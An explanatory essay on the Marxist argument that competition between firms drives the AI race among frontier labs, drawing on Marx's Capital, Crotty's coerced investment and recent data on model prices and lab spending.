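# Competitive accumulation as a Marxist explanation of the AI race

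## The argument and who makes it

Competitive accumulation is a Marxist explanation of the AI race, in which developers speed up or spend less on safety because others may get ahead. The race continues even though several of the people leading it have warned that it could end in catastrophe. In its simplest form, the explanation is that competition between firms causes the race, not the executives who run them. A firm that held back would lose its customers and investors to rivals that did not, and a new chief executive would face the same problem.

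The American writer John Ganz gave a short version of the argument in the 2026 essay *Marx, Keynes and AI*. It does not depend on chief executives being bad people, though Ganz grants that some are. Even a benevolent boss who does not want to lay anybody off has to cut costs if competitors are cutting theirs, because a bankrupt firm employs no one. A boss who gave up on profit would also soon face pressure from the firm's bankers. Each firm does what is best for itself, but all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated, which social scientists call a collective action problem.

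The argument concerns the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Alibaba and DeepSeek in China slightly behind. The word "lab" is slightly misleading, because besides doing research these companies sell subscriptions, seek investment and fill large data centres with chips. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, OpenAI reached a valuation of $300 billion after a $40 billion funding round in 2025. People who invest at that price expect to make a profit.

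To a Marxist, that expectation is what makes the lab a capital. In everyday speech capital is a stock of money or machines. Marxists use the word for money or assets that somebody puts to work in order to get more money back, and also for a single firm, seen as a unit that must keep doing this. A billion dollars in a vault is not capital in this sense, while a billion dollars' worth of chips training a model for sale is. Accumulation is the next step: the firm turns its profit back into larger or better means of production instead of letting its owners consume it. For a lab, that means more chips, data and electricity. (A lab that loses money can do the same with its investors' funds, on the strength of profits it has yet to make, which already stretches the textbook case a little.)

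The term is "many capitals" rather than "business" because business as a whole never makes decisions. Even if the owner of every AI company privately agreed that slower would be safer, each would still have to guess what the others were going to do. *Reflections on Rezgar Akrawi's Article on Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website libcom, makes the related point that AI operates among different forms of capital and the rivalries between them, rather than inside an abstract "capitalism". Its examples include industry, finance and digital platforms. The argument about the race depends on a narrower kind of rivalry, between firms in the same line of business.

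### Who has applied it to AI

Marxists were writing about the race within months of ChatGPT's release. Brendan Cooney's 2023 piece *The Dystopian Promise of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* described every large technology company joining the race once capitalists and states had glimpsed what the new models could do. Cooney also discussed a leaked memo in which an anonymous Google employee argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage that keeps rivals out. If the memo was right, any company in the lead would have to keep working to stay there. Cooney was less sure, and expected the big companies' control of data and computing power to protect them for some time.

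The fullest treatment is Anne Alexander's *The AI arms race*, which the Marxist quarterly International Socialism posted in July 2025. Alexander calls the growing competition between capitals, and between states, the industry's most striking feature, and traces it through electricity, chips, training data and model design. The examples include DeepSeek's release of a cheap and capable model in January 2025, which cut the market value of the chip designer Nvidia by $593 billion, and Amazon's plan to spend about $100 billion in 2025, a fifth of what Alexander estimates it had spent on property and equipment since 2008. These figures show that the rivalry is intense. They are less clear evidence that it compels companies to spend, since a company may invest $100 billion because it hopes to profit as easily as because it fears its competitors.

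Alexander also criticises another Marxist, Matteo Pasquinelli, whose *The Eye of the Master* (2023) is a social history of AI that explains automation through the division of labour. Alexander thinks the book is important, but faults Pasquinelli for not engaging with how "competition between many masters is fundamental to capital accumulation" and for paying too little attention to states. In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2026) agrees that the book kept mostly to a labour theory of automation, and tries to combine that theory with others, including some that treat automation as part of an economic process but usually explain little about its design. The two positions are closer than the criticism suggests, because Pasquinelli mainly wants to know why the machines took the form they did, while Alexander wants to know why firms and governments are investing so much in them so fast.

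An earlier piece, *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), was a cover story in Jacobin, an American socialist magazine. Its author, the journalist Garrison Lovely, had spent five months on the debate over human extinction and the economic forces behind AI. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Lovely complained that the left was not seriously engaging with the technology and warned that developers would become harder to rein in as their systems became more valuable. Lovely saw the deepest divide as the one between people trying to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it more human.

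That emphasises profit, as does a good deal of left-wing writing about AI. Nick Couldry's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (Jacobin, 2026) blames a computational power "driven solely by profit-seeking". In *AI: heading for the Holy Grail?* (2026), the Marxist economist Michael Roberts argues that the labs will not stop spending because artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as capable as people across the board, would let companies do away with workers and maximise their profits. This may all be true, but it is a different explanation from competitive accumulation, because a monopolist with no rivals would want that machine just as much. Removing a firm's rivals would change little if its motive is greed, but would let it take its time if it is driven by competition.

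Lovely has since put more of the blame on individuals. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's book *Obsolete*, quotes the charge that "a tiny group of people" with very rich backers is trying to make everyone else obsolete. The publisher's description lists the belief that nobody can stop this among the errors the book sets out to correct. Both points are in tension with the idea that the executives hardly matter.

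### From buying AI to building it

Ganz's essay does not fully explain the labs. It responds to *The AI Layoff Trap*, a paper by two economists that models firms replacing workers with AI. Each firm keeps all the savings in wages but bears only part of the resulting loss in consumer spending, because the rest falls on its rivals. As a result, all the firms automate too much, and even their owners end up worse off.

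These firms adopt AI, whereas frontier labs sell it. Competition among weavers can make a loom-maker rich without putting the loom-maker under any pressure, provided nobody else makes looms. To extend the argument to the labs, one has to add that there are several of them and that customers and investors can and do move to whichever has the better model. Ganz does not set out to show this. He does mention that countries also fear falling behind one another, but that is a separate matter.

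Krist WM, in *The Gamble*, an essay for the group Plan C, applies the idea directly to developers through the example of a baker called Sam, who becomes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, by the end of the essay. Sam buys a dough-mixing machine that raises output from 100 loaves a day to 200. For a while Sam sells at the old price with lower costs and keeps the difference, which Marx called extra surplus value. Then the other bakers have to buy the machine or go out of business, and Sam still has to keep up because one of them may find a better machine. Krist WM concludes that no capitalist can opt out, and blames the structure rather than anyone's morals.

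The joke overlooks a difference between baking and AI. Sam's machine makes the same loaf more cheaply, while a lab that trains a new frontier model usually spends more than before to make a different and better product, and has to hope that enough people will pay for it. Labs may well face the same compulsion, but showing this requires an argument about AI in particular, which the bread example doesn't provide.

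### The five premises

With that step written in, the argument has five parts:

1. Competition forces firms to keep accumulating.
2. For AI developers, keeping up means building more capable models.
3. Frontier labs are subject to this pressure despite their missions and their unusual ownership.
4. Changing the people in charge would therefore change little.
5. So restraint by one lab fails unless it binds all of them, or unless the competition itself is removed.

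The argument depends heavily on how strongly one reads "forces". Marx wrote of the coercive laws of competition, which suggests that a firm must invest or fail. In *The anarchic AI race*, Booth (2025) describes a weaker pressure, in which investors crowd into a promising technology because they hope for super-profits and fear missing out, as they did with the railways and the internet. A firm that misses out may still survive. Google could probably sit out an AI boom and live on its other businesses for years, while a company that sells only models could not. Where competition only makes restraint expensive, executives still have a choice, so it matters again who they are.

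Not all Marxists put rivalry at the centre. Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI* treats the AI boom as a new stage in the concentration of "monopoly-finance capital", and says the companies behind the great data centres can be counted on one hand. A few giant firms can compete as fiercely as many small ones, but they can also reach agreements more easily, so anyone who expects monopoly has less reason to rule out a truce.

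The second premise holds as long as customers and investors reward the lab with the better model, even if AGI is distant or impossible. Marxists who disagree sharply about the technology can therefore still agree that the labs have to keep up with one another. Villarreal (2026), in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, argues that present methods are on track for AGI, expects it by 2040, and criticizes the left for dismissing the prospect as marketing. Wittekindt (2026), in *Is AI going to kill us all?*, argues that today's technology cannot produce an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Recent evidence favors Villarreal. Within a year of a confident left-wing forecast that progress would stall, models had solved long-open mathematical problems and AI agents had broken into a real company's systems.

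Keeping up may not always mean building a better model. According to *On the Altar of the Techno Gods* (2026), OpenAI has unfinished memory chips sitting unused in its warehouses, where competitors cannot use them. If so, competition led the firm to deprive its rivals of parts, which makes nobody's model more capable and might even slow the field down.

OpenAI is the obvious case to consider on missions and ownership. It began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity. In *Missing from the Future*, jodi7768 describes how quickly this changed once the founders began to worry about the race and saw how much the work would cost. The third premise would lead us to expect this. But jodi7768 also suspects that the labs' models are largely "a billionaire ego-project", and if egos are driving the project, people with different egos might have taken it in a different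 direction.

The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, draws on a book by the journalist Kevin Roose to trace the race to the rivalry among Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. Each distrusts the others with very powerful AI and sincerely believes that his own company ought to win. They already have plenty of money. On this account, founders who trusted one another might have raced less hard or not at all. A Marxist can answer that competition selects its leaders, because investors do not give billions to a founder who is content to come third.

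Testimony from one former researcher gives the Marxist explanation a little support. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In a post quoted by Wittekindt, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". By his account, two labs with different leaders behaved the same way. But he is only one witness, and the two sets of leaders are hardly independent of each other, since Amodei worked at OpenAI before founding Anthropic.

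The last premise conflates two ways restraint can fail. A lab that stops training or releasing models may fall so far behind that it cannot carry on, or it may survive while its rivals build the dangerous system anyway. Only the first concerns the survival of a capital, since the second would frustrate a charity or a university just as much. The premise is also compatible with two different remedies. *The AI Layoff Trap* proposes a tax on automation, which would leave firms competing but change which choices are profitable. Ganz considers the tax weak compared with the problem the paper identifies and wants society to coordinate investment, but someone could accept the whole diagnosis and still prefer the tax.

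Two other kinds of explanation overlap with much of this argument but don't draw on Marx. Game theorists model the race as a contest in which each developer weighs safety against speed given what the others may do, whether or not any of them seeks profit. Writers on structural risk study dangers that arise from actors' incentives and relations rather than from any one actor's accident or malice, and they count market competition as one of several sources.

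## How competition compels firms, according to Marx

The premise that competition forces firms to keep accumulating goes back to Marx's discussion of overwork in Victorian factories in *Capital Volume One* (1867). He quoted government inspectors who had caught mill-owners taking minutes from their workers' meal breaks, and he compared capital to a vampire and a werewolf. But he concluded that the overwork did not depend on the "good or ill will of the individual capitalist", because free competition imposed the tendencies of capitalism on each of them as "external coercive laws".

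Marx reasoned that long hours lowered a firm's costs. A mill that sent everybody home after ten hours got less work out of each day's wages than one that kept them for fourteen, so its cloth cost more to make. An owner who felt bad about the long hours would lose orders by shortening them. In 1863 some pottery owners asked for a law to limit hours instead of shortening them on their own.

Marx was "looking at things as a whole", and a kind owner might well survive on a smaller profit without changing how long most people in the trade worked. He also wrote that capital ignores workers' health "unless under compulsion from society", which leaves room for laws such as the Factory Acts. The passage therefore gives good support to the premise that changing the people in charge would change little, but less to the idea that any firm that holds back will fail.

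The evidence in the chapter doesn't always point to compulsion either. Some of it describes greed. One factory master told an inspector that ten extra minutes a day would earn him another thousand a year, and the inspectors thought that for many owners the profit from breaking the law was "a greater temptation than they can resist". The slump of 1857–58 is a better case for Marx. The inspector Leonard Horner counted 122 mills in his district that had closed for good and 143 standing idle, yet illegal overwork continued. Marx took this to mean that when there is less business, owners have to make more profit on what is left, but the inspectors' own report blamed "unscrupulous men".

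Firms can keep up with rivals by working people for longer or by investing. In chapter 24 of *Capital Volume One*, Marx argues that a capitalist has to keep extending his capital "in order to preserve it". The money needed to run a business in a given trade keeps rising, so a firm that stays the same size gradually becomes too small. Marx says the capitalist shares the miser's desire for wealth for its own sake, but that in the miser this is a personal quirk, while in the capitalist it is the effect of a social mechanism in which he is "but one of the wheels".

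In the same chapter, Marx mocks the creed of the classical economists with the line "Accumulate, accumulate! That is Moses and the prophets!", which people often quote as his own summary of the compulsion. A few paragraphs earlier he describes how the manufacturers of Manchester lived. In the early eighteenth century one of them could cause a scandal by serving guests a pint of foreign wine. By the end of the century they were living in luxury, and their businesses had still grown. Marx says that a capitalist's spending can rise along with his accumulation without either restricting the other. So a firm has to reinvest enough to stay in business, an amount that depends on what its rivals are doing, but its owners can choose what to do with the rest.

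### The worked example

Chapter 12 of *Capital Volume One* shows this with figures in old British money, which had twelve pence (12d) to the shilling. The figures are based on the labour theory of value, which holds that a product's value depends on the labour time normally needed in its trade to make it.

A worker makes 12 articles in a 12-hour day. Each article uses sixpence of materials and equipment, and the hour of labour adds another sixpence, so it sells for a shilling. The employer pays five shillings in wages for the day and has one shilling left after all costs.

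Now one employer finds a way to make 24 articles in the same day. Each contains only half an hour of labour, so by its own labour time it is worth 9d. Everybody else in the trade still needs a full hour, so the social value, which sets the going price, remains 12d. At that price the employer could collect an extra 3d on each article, but there are now twice as many to sell, and the employer must charge less to attract more buyers. Marx supposes a price of 10d, which is less than anyone else charges but still a penny more than the article's own value, and that penny is the extra surplus value.

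The table gives the result for one worker's day. Marx supplies the figures for the first two columns, and the other two follow from them by arithmetic.

| | Everyone on the old method | Innovator | Rival still on the old method | Everyone on the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles made | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| Price of each | 12d | 10d | 10d | 9d |
| Sales | 12s | 20s | 10s | 18s |
| Materials and equipment | 6s | 12s | 6s | 12s |
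| Wages | 5s | 5s | 5s | 5s |
| Left for the employer | 1s | 3s | −1s | 1s |

The innovator triples the daily surplus from one shilling to three. The rivals' methods have not changed, and each article still costs them 11d to make (6d for materials and equipment and 5d in wages). Once they have to match the price of 10d, they lose a penny on each article, which turns their daily surplus of one shilling per worker into a loss of one shilling.

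Employers using the old method could respond by working people longer. At a price of 10d, they would break even by keeping each worker for 15 hours on the same wages. This connects the example with the chapter on overwork, since one employer's better method can lengthen the working day in mills that haven't adopted it. But a day has only 24 hours, so these employers eventually have to copy the method or leave the trade.

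As more firms copy it, the labour that the trade normally needs falls to half an hour and the price falls to 9d. The extra surplus value disappears. Each employer is back to a shilling a day per worker, but now lays out 17 shillings to get it instead of 11, so the return drops from about 9 per cent to about 6. This is the collective action problem again for the employers, though their customers now pay a quarter less. Marx adds that if the article is something workers buy, wages can eventually fall too, and then employers as a class do gain.

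Every firm's costs are now 8½d, but the pressure to cut them continues. Whoever finds a way to make the article for 7d will have the same advantage the innovator had, and the others will have to follow again.

The pressure in the example isn't the same for everybody. Marx writes that each capitalist has "a motive" to cheapen the product, and that the law of value "forces his competitors to adopt the new method". The innovator was already making a shilling a day and adopted the method to make more. Only his competitors had no choice. One can argue that the innovator had to move too, because somebody else would otherwise have done it. That argument rests on a belief about rivals, which is reasonable in a trade that has been through the cycle several times but may be wrong.

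The example also makes it look easier than it usually is for rivals to adopt a new method. The method in the example costs nothing to introduce, whereas Krist WM's baker had to buy the dough mixer. If a method requires an expensive machine, a rival needs savings or a lender, and may decide that the business is no longer worth continuing. And if every firm doubles its output, the trade has to find buyers for twice as many articles. If it can't, some firms will have to close even though they adopted the new method.

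### How winners absorb losers

Marx wrote that "one capitalist always kills many", and his theory of centralisation explains what happens to the firms that close. In centralisation, a firm grows by taking over capital that already exists, either through a merger or by buying a failing competitor. This is much faster than accumulation, because the firm doesn't have to wait for profits to come in. It also leads to further centralisation, because large firms can usually produce more cheaply than small ones and so keep outcompeting them.

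Credit speeds this up. In Marx's account, it begins as a modest help to business and becomes a competitive weapon, because a firm that can draw on the savings of thousands of people can outspend one that relies on its own profits. He thought the world would still have no railways if it had waited for individual firms to save up for them. His argument therefore fits a company that loses money while building on an enormous scale with investors' funds better than the bakery example suggests.

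In *Capital Vol. III Part III*, published after his death, Marx adds that falling profits hasten the process. They push small owners out of business and discourage new firms from starting. In *Competition*, the economist Giulio Palermo (2017) concludes from this argument that competition tends to produce its opposite, market power and monopoly.

If stronger firms keep absorbing weaker ones, a trade may eventually have no rivals left, which makes it hard to use competition as a permanent explanation of how firms behave. Marx did mention forces that counter this concentration. Families divide their fortunes among heirs, and small capitals that can no longer survive in an old industry crowd into new ones. Whether these forces are strong enough has to be judged industry by industry. Once only two or three giant firms remain, the argument depends on how they behave towards one another, which the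 coercive laws of competition were supposed to make irrelevant.

### Does competition cause the pressure or pass it on?

Marxists disagree about how much competition explains. Marx himself didn't think anyone could understand it on its own. In chapter 12 he compares it to the apparent movement of the stars, which makes sense only to someone who knows how they really move. He had gone further in the *Grundrisse*, a set of notebooks from 1857–58, where he called competition "nothing other than the inner nature of capital", which firms experience as pressure from one another. On this view, the drive to accumulate would have no end point even without rivals, but rivals prevent individual owners from stopping early.

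Palermo defends this order of explanation. Competition can divide profit among firms, as some other mechanism could, but no such mechanism can create the profit it divides. Profit must therefore come from something all capitals share, which for Marx is the employment of workers who produce more value than they receive in wages. On this account, competition is "essentially the enforcer of capital's laws".

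If one accepts its premises, this is a good argument about where profit comes from, but a weaker one about where the pressure on firms comes from. Someone could agree that rivalry creates no profit and still think that an owner without rivals would be free to stop at a comfortable level. Palermo comes close to this view, since he also holds that competition forces firms to keep changing how they work to survive.

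The American historian Robert Brenner gives rivalry a much more central role. He distinguishes the "vertical" relation between exploiters and the people who work for them from the "horizontal" relations among the exploiters themselves. He used the horizontal relations to explain why manufacturing profits fell in the rich countries from the late 1960s. In his account, too many firms in the United States, Germany and Japan were making the same goods, and high-cost firms stayed in the market because they had already paid for their factories.

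Marx's figures can show how that happens. Suppose that twopence of the rival's 11d is wear on machines it already owns. Its cash costs are then only 9d, so at a price of 10d it can carry on for years. It earns too little to replace the machines, but its output helps to hold the price down for everyone else. Palermo writes that competitors have no real choice except to follow an innovation or be driven out. Brenner's high-cost firms found a third option, at least for a while. (A firm in that position may also invest just to stay alive, which the economist James Crotty called coerced investment.)

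Brenner's critics objected that a Marxist theory of competition has to begin with the relation between capital and labour, and they cited Marx's remark that competition only carries out capital's laws. Some added that Brenner had returned to the economics of Adam Smith, who had blamed falling profits on competition. Brenner had himself become known for accusing other Marxists of following Smith. But quoting Marx's view of competition can't establish why profits fell.

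Scholars disagree about what Marx thought. According to Michael Heinrich, in *Capital after MEGA*, the strict separation between "capital in general" and competition belongs to a project that Marx pursued from 1857 to 1863, and *Capital* is a different project. Palermo describes a long argument over this change. Roman Rosdolsky thought that Marx gave up the separation because he found he could not describe capital without competition. Fred Moseley thinks Marx gave up little more than the name. The comparison with the stars suggests that Moseley is at least partly right, since Marx published it in 1867, well after the change of plan.

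The Danish philosopher Søren Mau (2019), in *Mute Compulsion*, takes a position between the two camps that is probably the most useful for thinking about firms. He borrows Brenner's distinction to argue that the market gives rise to forms of power that cannot be reduced to the power of employers over workers. In a later article, Mau (2021) argues that a society organised around markets needs a class of people who have to work for wages, but that the existence of this class does not by itself produce competition among their employers. Once there is competition, it creates averages that every firm has to meet. In his phrase, the market sends out "compulsory commands" as well as information about prices.

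Mau also stresses that competition unites capitalists as well as dividing them. He borrows Marx's phrase "hostile brothers" to describe them, because they fight over the proceeds of other people's work but share an interest in keeping that work profitable. Firms in the same industry can therefore agree about wages or taxes and still be unable to agree to slow down.

This dispute affects what one should expect if the rivalry in an industry stopped. Suppose all the firms in Marx's trade merged. Palermo distinguishes two pressures, and the merger would end only one of them. Firms within a trade have to match one another's methods. That pressure would end, so the merged firm would no longer need to introduce a method this year because a competitor might introduce it next year. But investors also move their money between trades in search of better returns. The merged firm would still have to offer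 them roughly what they could get elsewhere, so it would go on trying to grow.

Nobody could run the same experiment on the whole economy. The *Grundrisse* adds that capital "can only exist as many capitals", so for Marx the drive to accumulate and the rivalry are inseparable, and it makes little sense to ask which would survive without the other. We can ask this about a single industry, where much of the hurry seems to come from the rivals.

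### What depends on the labour theory of value

Most economists today reject the labour theory of value, but little of Marx's mechanism depends on it. The rivals lose money because an article that costs them 11d to make sells for 10d, while the innovator can make it for 8½d. They have to change something because of these ordinary costs and prices, regardless of where value comes from.

The theory does affect where the price settles. In Marx's example it falls to 9d because each article now contains that much value. On a more conventional account, firms would cut their prices until they were earning a normal return. If that return is what employers were getting at the start, a shilling on every 11 shillings laid out, the price settles at about 9¼d and each employer keeps about 18½d a day per worker instead of 12d. The innovator's advantage disappears in both cases, but on the conventional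 account it no longer follows that everyone invests more and ends up with a lower return.

Marx himself doesn't insist on a price of 9d. As Palermo explains, Marx accepts in the third volume of *Capital* that competition evens out profit rates between industries, which moves prices away from values. But he still claims that total profit depends on the total amount of unpaid labour. Without that link, he wrote, the average rate of profit would be "the average of nothing" and could as easily be 1,000 per cent as 10. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks competition alone explains the level of profit. Competition still puts pressure on a firm that loses a penny on every sale, whatever determines the general level of profit.

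Marx also attributes the innovator's gain to the workers' labour. He argues that unusually productive labour counts as more intense labour and so creates more value per hour. The worker now covers the day's wages in 7½ hours instead of 10, and works the other 4½ for the employer. Someone who rejects the theory would attribute the gain to lower costs and treat whether the worker deserves a share as a separate question, but the innovator's rival faces the same competitive pressure under either explanation.

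The prediction that profits must fall over time is harder to defend. Marx expected it because he thought that only living labour produces surplus value, and firms keep replacing labour with machines. Palermo acknowledges that Marxists dispute the prediction heavily, but he argues that the tendency follows logically from the contradictions of capital and that actual profits do not prove that it exists. That may rescue the theory, but if no profit figures could confirm or refute the tendency, it is not much help in finding out whether a particular group of firms is under pressure. Centralisation does not depend on the tendency, since large firms would still have lower costs and easier credit without it.

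Mau avoids most of these problems by denying that the theory of value was ever meant to explain prices. He reads it as an account of how a society coordinates work when separate producers decide what to make and find out only afterwards whether anybody wants it. This reading gives up Marx's calculations in shillings and pence, but it identifies what makes competition coercive. Firms have to meet the market's standards because they can survive only by selling what they make.

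That dependence varies considerably from firm to firm. The rivals in Marx's example sell an article that customers can't tell apart from the innovator's, and they are free to copy the new method. If the innovator had a patent, they could not copy the method, and the result would be a monopoly instead of a race. If some customers preferred the old article, its makers might go on charging a shilling for it. A firm with a rich parent company can lose its shilling a day for as long as the parent is willing to cover the loss.

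## Why a lab must keep building more capable models

The rivals in Marx's example all make the same article and only have to match one another's costs. A weaver who did so could have gone on weaving the same cloth for decades. Labs cut their costs too, but they compete mainly by replacing their product with a better one every few months. They also spend heavily to secure a place in markets that barely exist yet. Marx's arithmetic doesn't show that a firm has to do either of these things.

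A Marxist explanation of the AI race needs a reason why a firm would have to invest in its future position even when the investment looks unlikely to pay off. James Crotty's theory of coerced investment supplies that reason, though he was writing about factories. The explanation also needs evidence that a lab would suffer if it stopped improving its models, and that it couldn't compete just as well by being cheaper or more reliable. That evidence is more recent than Crotty's theory, and it is mixed.

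### Crotty's coerced investment

Crotty spent much of his career combining Marx with Keynes. According to *The Intellectual Odyssey of James R. Crotty* (Orhangazi and Dymski, 2023), he thought Marx had the better theory of production, but that Keynes was right to start from money, finance and uncertainty.

*Rethinking Marxian Investment Theory* (Crotty, 1993) used this combination to explain how American manufacturers had been investing over the previous fifteen years. *The Impact of Profitability, Financial Fragility and Competitive Regime Shifts* (Crotty and Goldstein, 1992) describes firms that responded to foreign competition by borrowing for large cost-cutting projects while their profits were collapsing. This was puzzling, because a firm that expects less profit ought to invest less.

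Crotty's explanation starts with equipment that is hard to sell. *Slow Growth, Destructive Competition, and Low Road Labor Relations* (Crotty, 2000) cites a study of the aerospace industry in which machinery leaving the industry sold for about a third of its replacement cost. A firm that leaves such an industry loses most of its investment, so it will often stay even when profits are poor.

These industries also have high fixed costs. Crotty writes a firm's total cost as C = k + xQ, where k is the fixed cost, x is the cost of each additional unit and Q is the number of units. The average cost of a unit is then k/Q + x, which is always more than x. Like Brenner's high-cost manufacturers, firms in a price war keep selling at any price above x, but if the price stays close to x, none of them recovers k.

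Firms in this position do well only if they all hold back somewhat. The economist Joseph Schumpeter called this "corespective" competition. Rivals still fight for customers, but they avoid price wars and don't build much more capacity than they expect to need. Crotty thought the big American car and steel companies behaved this way for about 25 years after the Second World War.

The restraint breaks down when many new firms enter or demand slows. Prices then fall below average cost, and some firms will have to leave, but nobody knows which. Each firm faces a certain loss if it leaves and some chance of large profits if it outlasts the others, so most stay. Those that stay have to invest in cheaper methods, better quality and new products, because a firm that only runs its old plant will be among the first to fail. Crotty (2002) argues in *The Effects of Increased Product Market Competition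 and Changes in Financial Markets* that this coerced investment is often rational for each firm, although it leaves the industry with too many factories and too much debt.

Suppose a firm's plant cost $900 million, would fetch $300 million if sold, and earns $90 million a year. Then a rival installs better machines. If the firm does nothing, its profit will drop to $20 million a year. If it borrows $400 million at 6 per cent to match the rival, it will earn $50 million a year before interest.

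| | Profit from the plant | Interest | Left each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's move | $90m | none | $90m |
| Sell up and lend the money at 6 per cent | none | +$18m | $18m |
| Stand still | $20m | none | $20m |
| Match the rival | $50m | −$24m | $26m |

If the firm invests, it will have put $1.3 billion into plant that earns less than 4 per cent, less than the interest rate on its loan. It invests anyway because the alternatives are worse. If the rival had held back, the firm would still be making $90 million.

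So far any economist would expect the firm to invest, since it is just choosing the largest number in the last column. Crotty had something stronger in mind. Suppose that the new machines add only $20 million a year to what the firm would earn by standing still, instead of $30 million. The interest now exceeds the gain, and on an ordinary calculation the firm should leave its plant alone. In Crotty and Goldstein's model it may still invest. Its managers believe in a critical market share, below which the firm would be too weak to survive an attack by larger competitors some years ahead. If standing still would take them below it, they accept worse results for as far ahead as they can plan. (Selling up might suit the owners better, but the managers in the model care most about the growth and safety of the firm itself, and treat dividends as a price they pay for being left in charge.)

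Crotty says that General Motors put $1.5 billion into its Saturn cars to avoid losing the $5 billion it had already invested. As stated, this sounds like the sunk cost fallacy, since the $5 billion was gone whatever the company did next. The reasoning works only if the Saturn plants, once improved, could earn more than a buyer would pay for them.

Crotty and Goldstein argue that competition can either raise or lower investment. Among firms that are showing restraint, it lowers profits and makes managers cautious, so investment falls. Competition pushes investment up only when it endangers the critical share, and even then lower profits and heavier debts push it down. They conclude that one can't tell from theory which effect is larger. They tested the model on American manufacturing between 1954 and 1988 and reported strong support for it. However, their statistics cover a whole sector, so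 they can fit a theory about managers' fears without showing what any manager feared.

### How well the labs fit

John Ganz applied Crotty's idea to AI in Unpopular Front. He writes that a company may think the technology is overhyped and likely to lower everyone's profits, and still find it riskier not to invest while its rivals spend billions.

The labs' costs fit the theory well. The cost of training a model is the k in Crotty's formula, and the cost of answering one more question is the x. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, OpenAI spent several million dollars on computing for GPT-3 and perhaps $50–100 million on GPT-4, and industry projections for a single training run go up to $1 billion. Every answer uses chips and electricity, so the article goes too far in treating a trained model as a kind of machine that can serve extra users at almost no cost.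 But a lab still has to recover a very large sum that it spent before the first sale.

In 2000 Lawrence Summers, then the US Treasury Secretary, predicted an economy of products with high initial costs, which firms would have reason to make only if they could gain temporary monopoly power. Crotty replied that if the initial costs are that high, a temporary monopoly may not last long enough to recover them. Whether a lab can recover its costs therefore depends heavily on how long it can stay ahead.

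The cost of leaving the race fits the Marxist explanation less well. A lab's trained models are very specialised and soon go out of date, but other companies can use its chips and data centres. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks the industry, notes that demand for AI chips continues to outstrip supply. A lab that gave up on frontier models in 2026 could probably have rented out its computing power at a good price, an option the owner of a redundant car factory does not have.

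The industries Crotty studied were also growing slowly. He thought strong demand would have made it easier for established firms to coexist with newcomers. The AI market has been growing very fast, so a company can lose market share while its sales rise. By Crotty's reasoning, the labs should be under less pressure than carmakers were in the 1990s, and the pressure should increase if growth slows.

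Like Crotty's firms, the labs do face uncertainty. Nobody knows whether the market will support two frontier labs or ten, or whether a lab that automates its own research will gain a permanent lead. For a lab, the equivalent of a critical market share might be how far it can fall behind the best model before customers, researchers and investors leave faster than it can win them back. If such a point exists, nobody knows where it is, so a cautious executive will want to stay well short of it.

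### How fast a lead loses its value

Falling prices are the best evidence that a lab must keep building more capable models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI released a model that did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

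The price of a given level of capability falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66 per cent in a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. At the faster rate, work that a lab could sell for a dollar in January would sell for 34 cents in April and 12 cents in July. Roodman and Bye suggest that labs may charge a premium for a new capability only briefly, before competition and better technology bring the price down. This premium closely resembles Marx's extra surplus value, except that the lab earns it by selling something new.

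Staying at the top costs more each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that although any fixed level of performance gets cheaper, the cost of running the best models rises 3- to 18-fold a year.

A falling price need not hurt a lab whose own costs are falling equally fast. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are less of a threat than they appear, because the leading labs' models are also getting cheaper at any given level of capability. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors are covering the labs' losses, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy to users. If so, the figures overstate the technical progress. But Crotty would also expect firms in a price war to sell below cost to keep their customers.

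Open-weight models limit how long a lab can charge high prices for an old capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days they take to match proprietary models' scores. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in some fields. In cybersecurity, Barry puts the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

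The labs overtake one another about as quickly. Globaia counts 12 times since March 2023 that the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index passed from one lab to another, or about once every four months. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place, with Google close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

These figures suggest that a lab that stopped improving its models would lose most of what it could charge for them within a year. They also suggest that a lab doesn't have to be first, since the lead has changed a dozen times and most of the labs that lost it have carried on, often winning it back. So the second premise is stronger if it claims that labs must keep pace than if it claims that they must win. A lab that stays 93 days behind the frontier still has to improve as fast as the leaders do, but it can wait to see what goes wrong with a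 rival's model before releasing its own.

### What the spending shows

The labs are spending as if they had to keep up. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reported from Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and made an operating loss of $567 million. It had also committed itself to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is more than thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, and that this spending is growing 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold at OpenAI.

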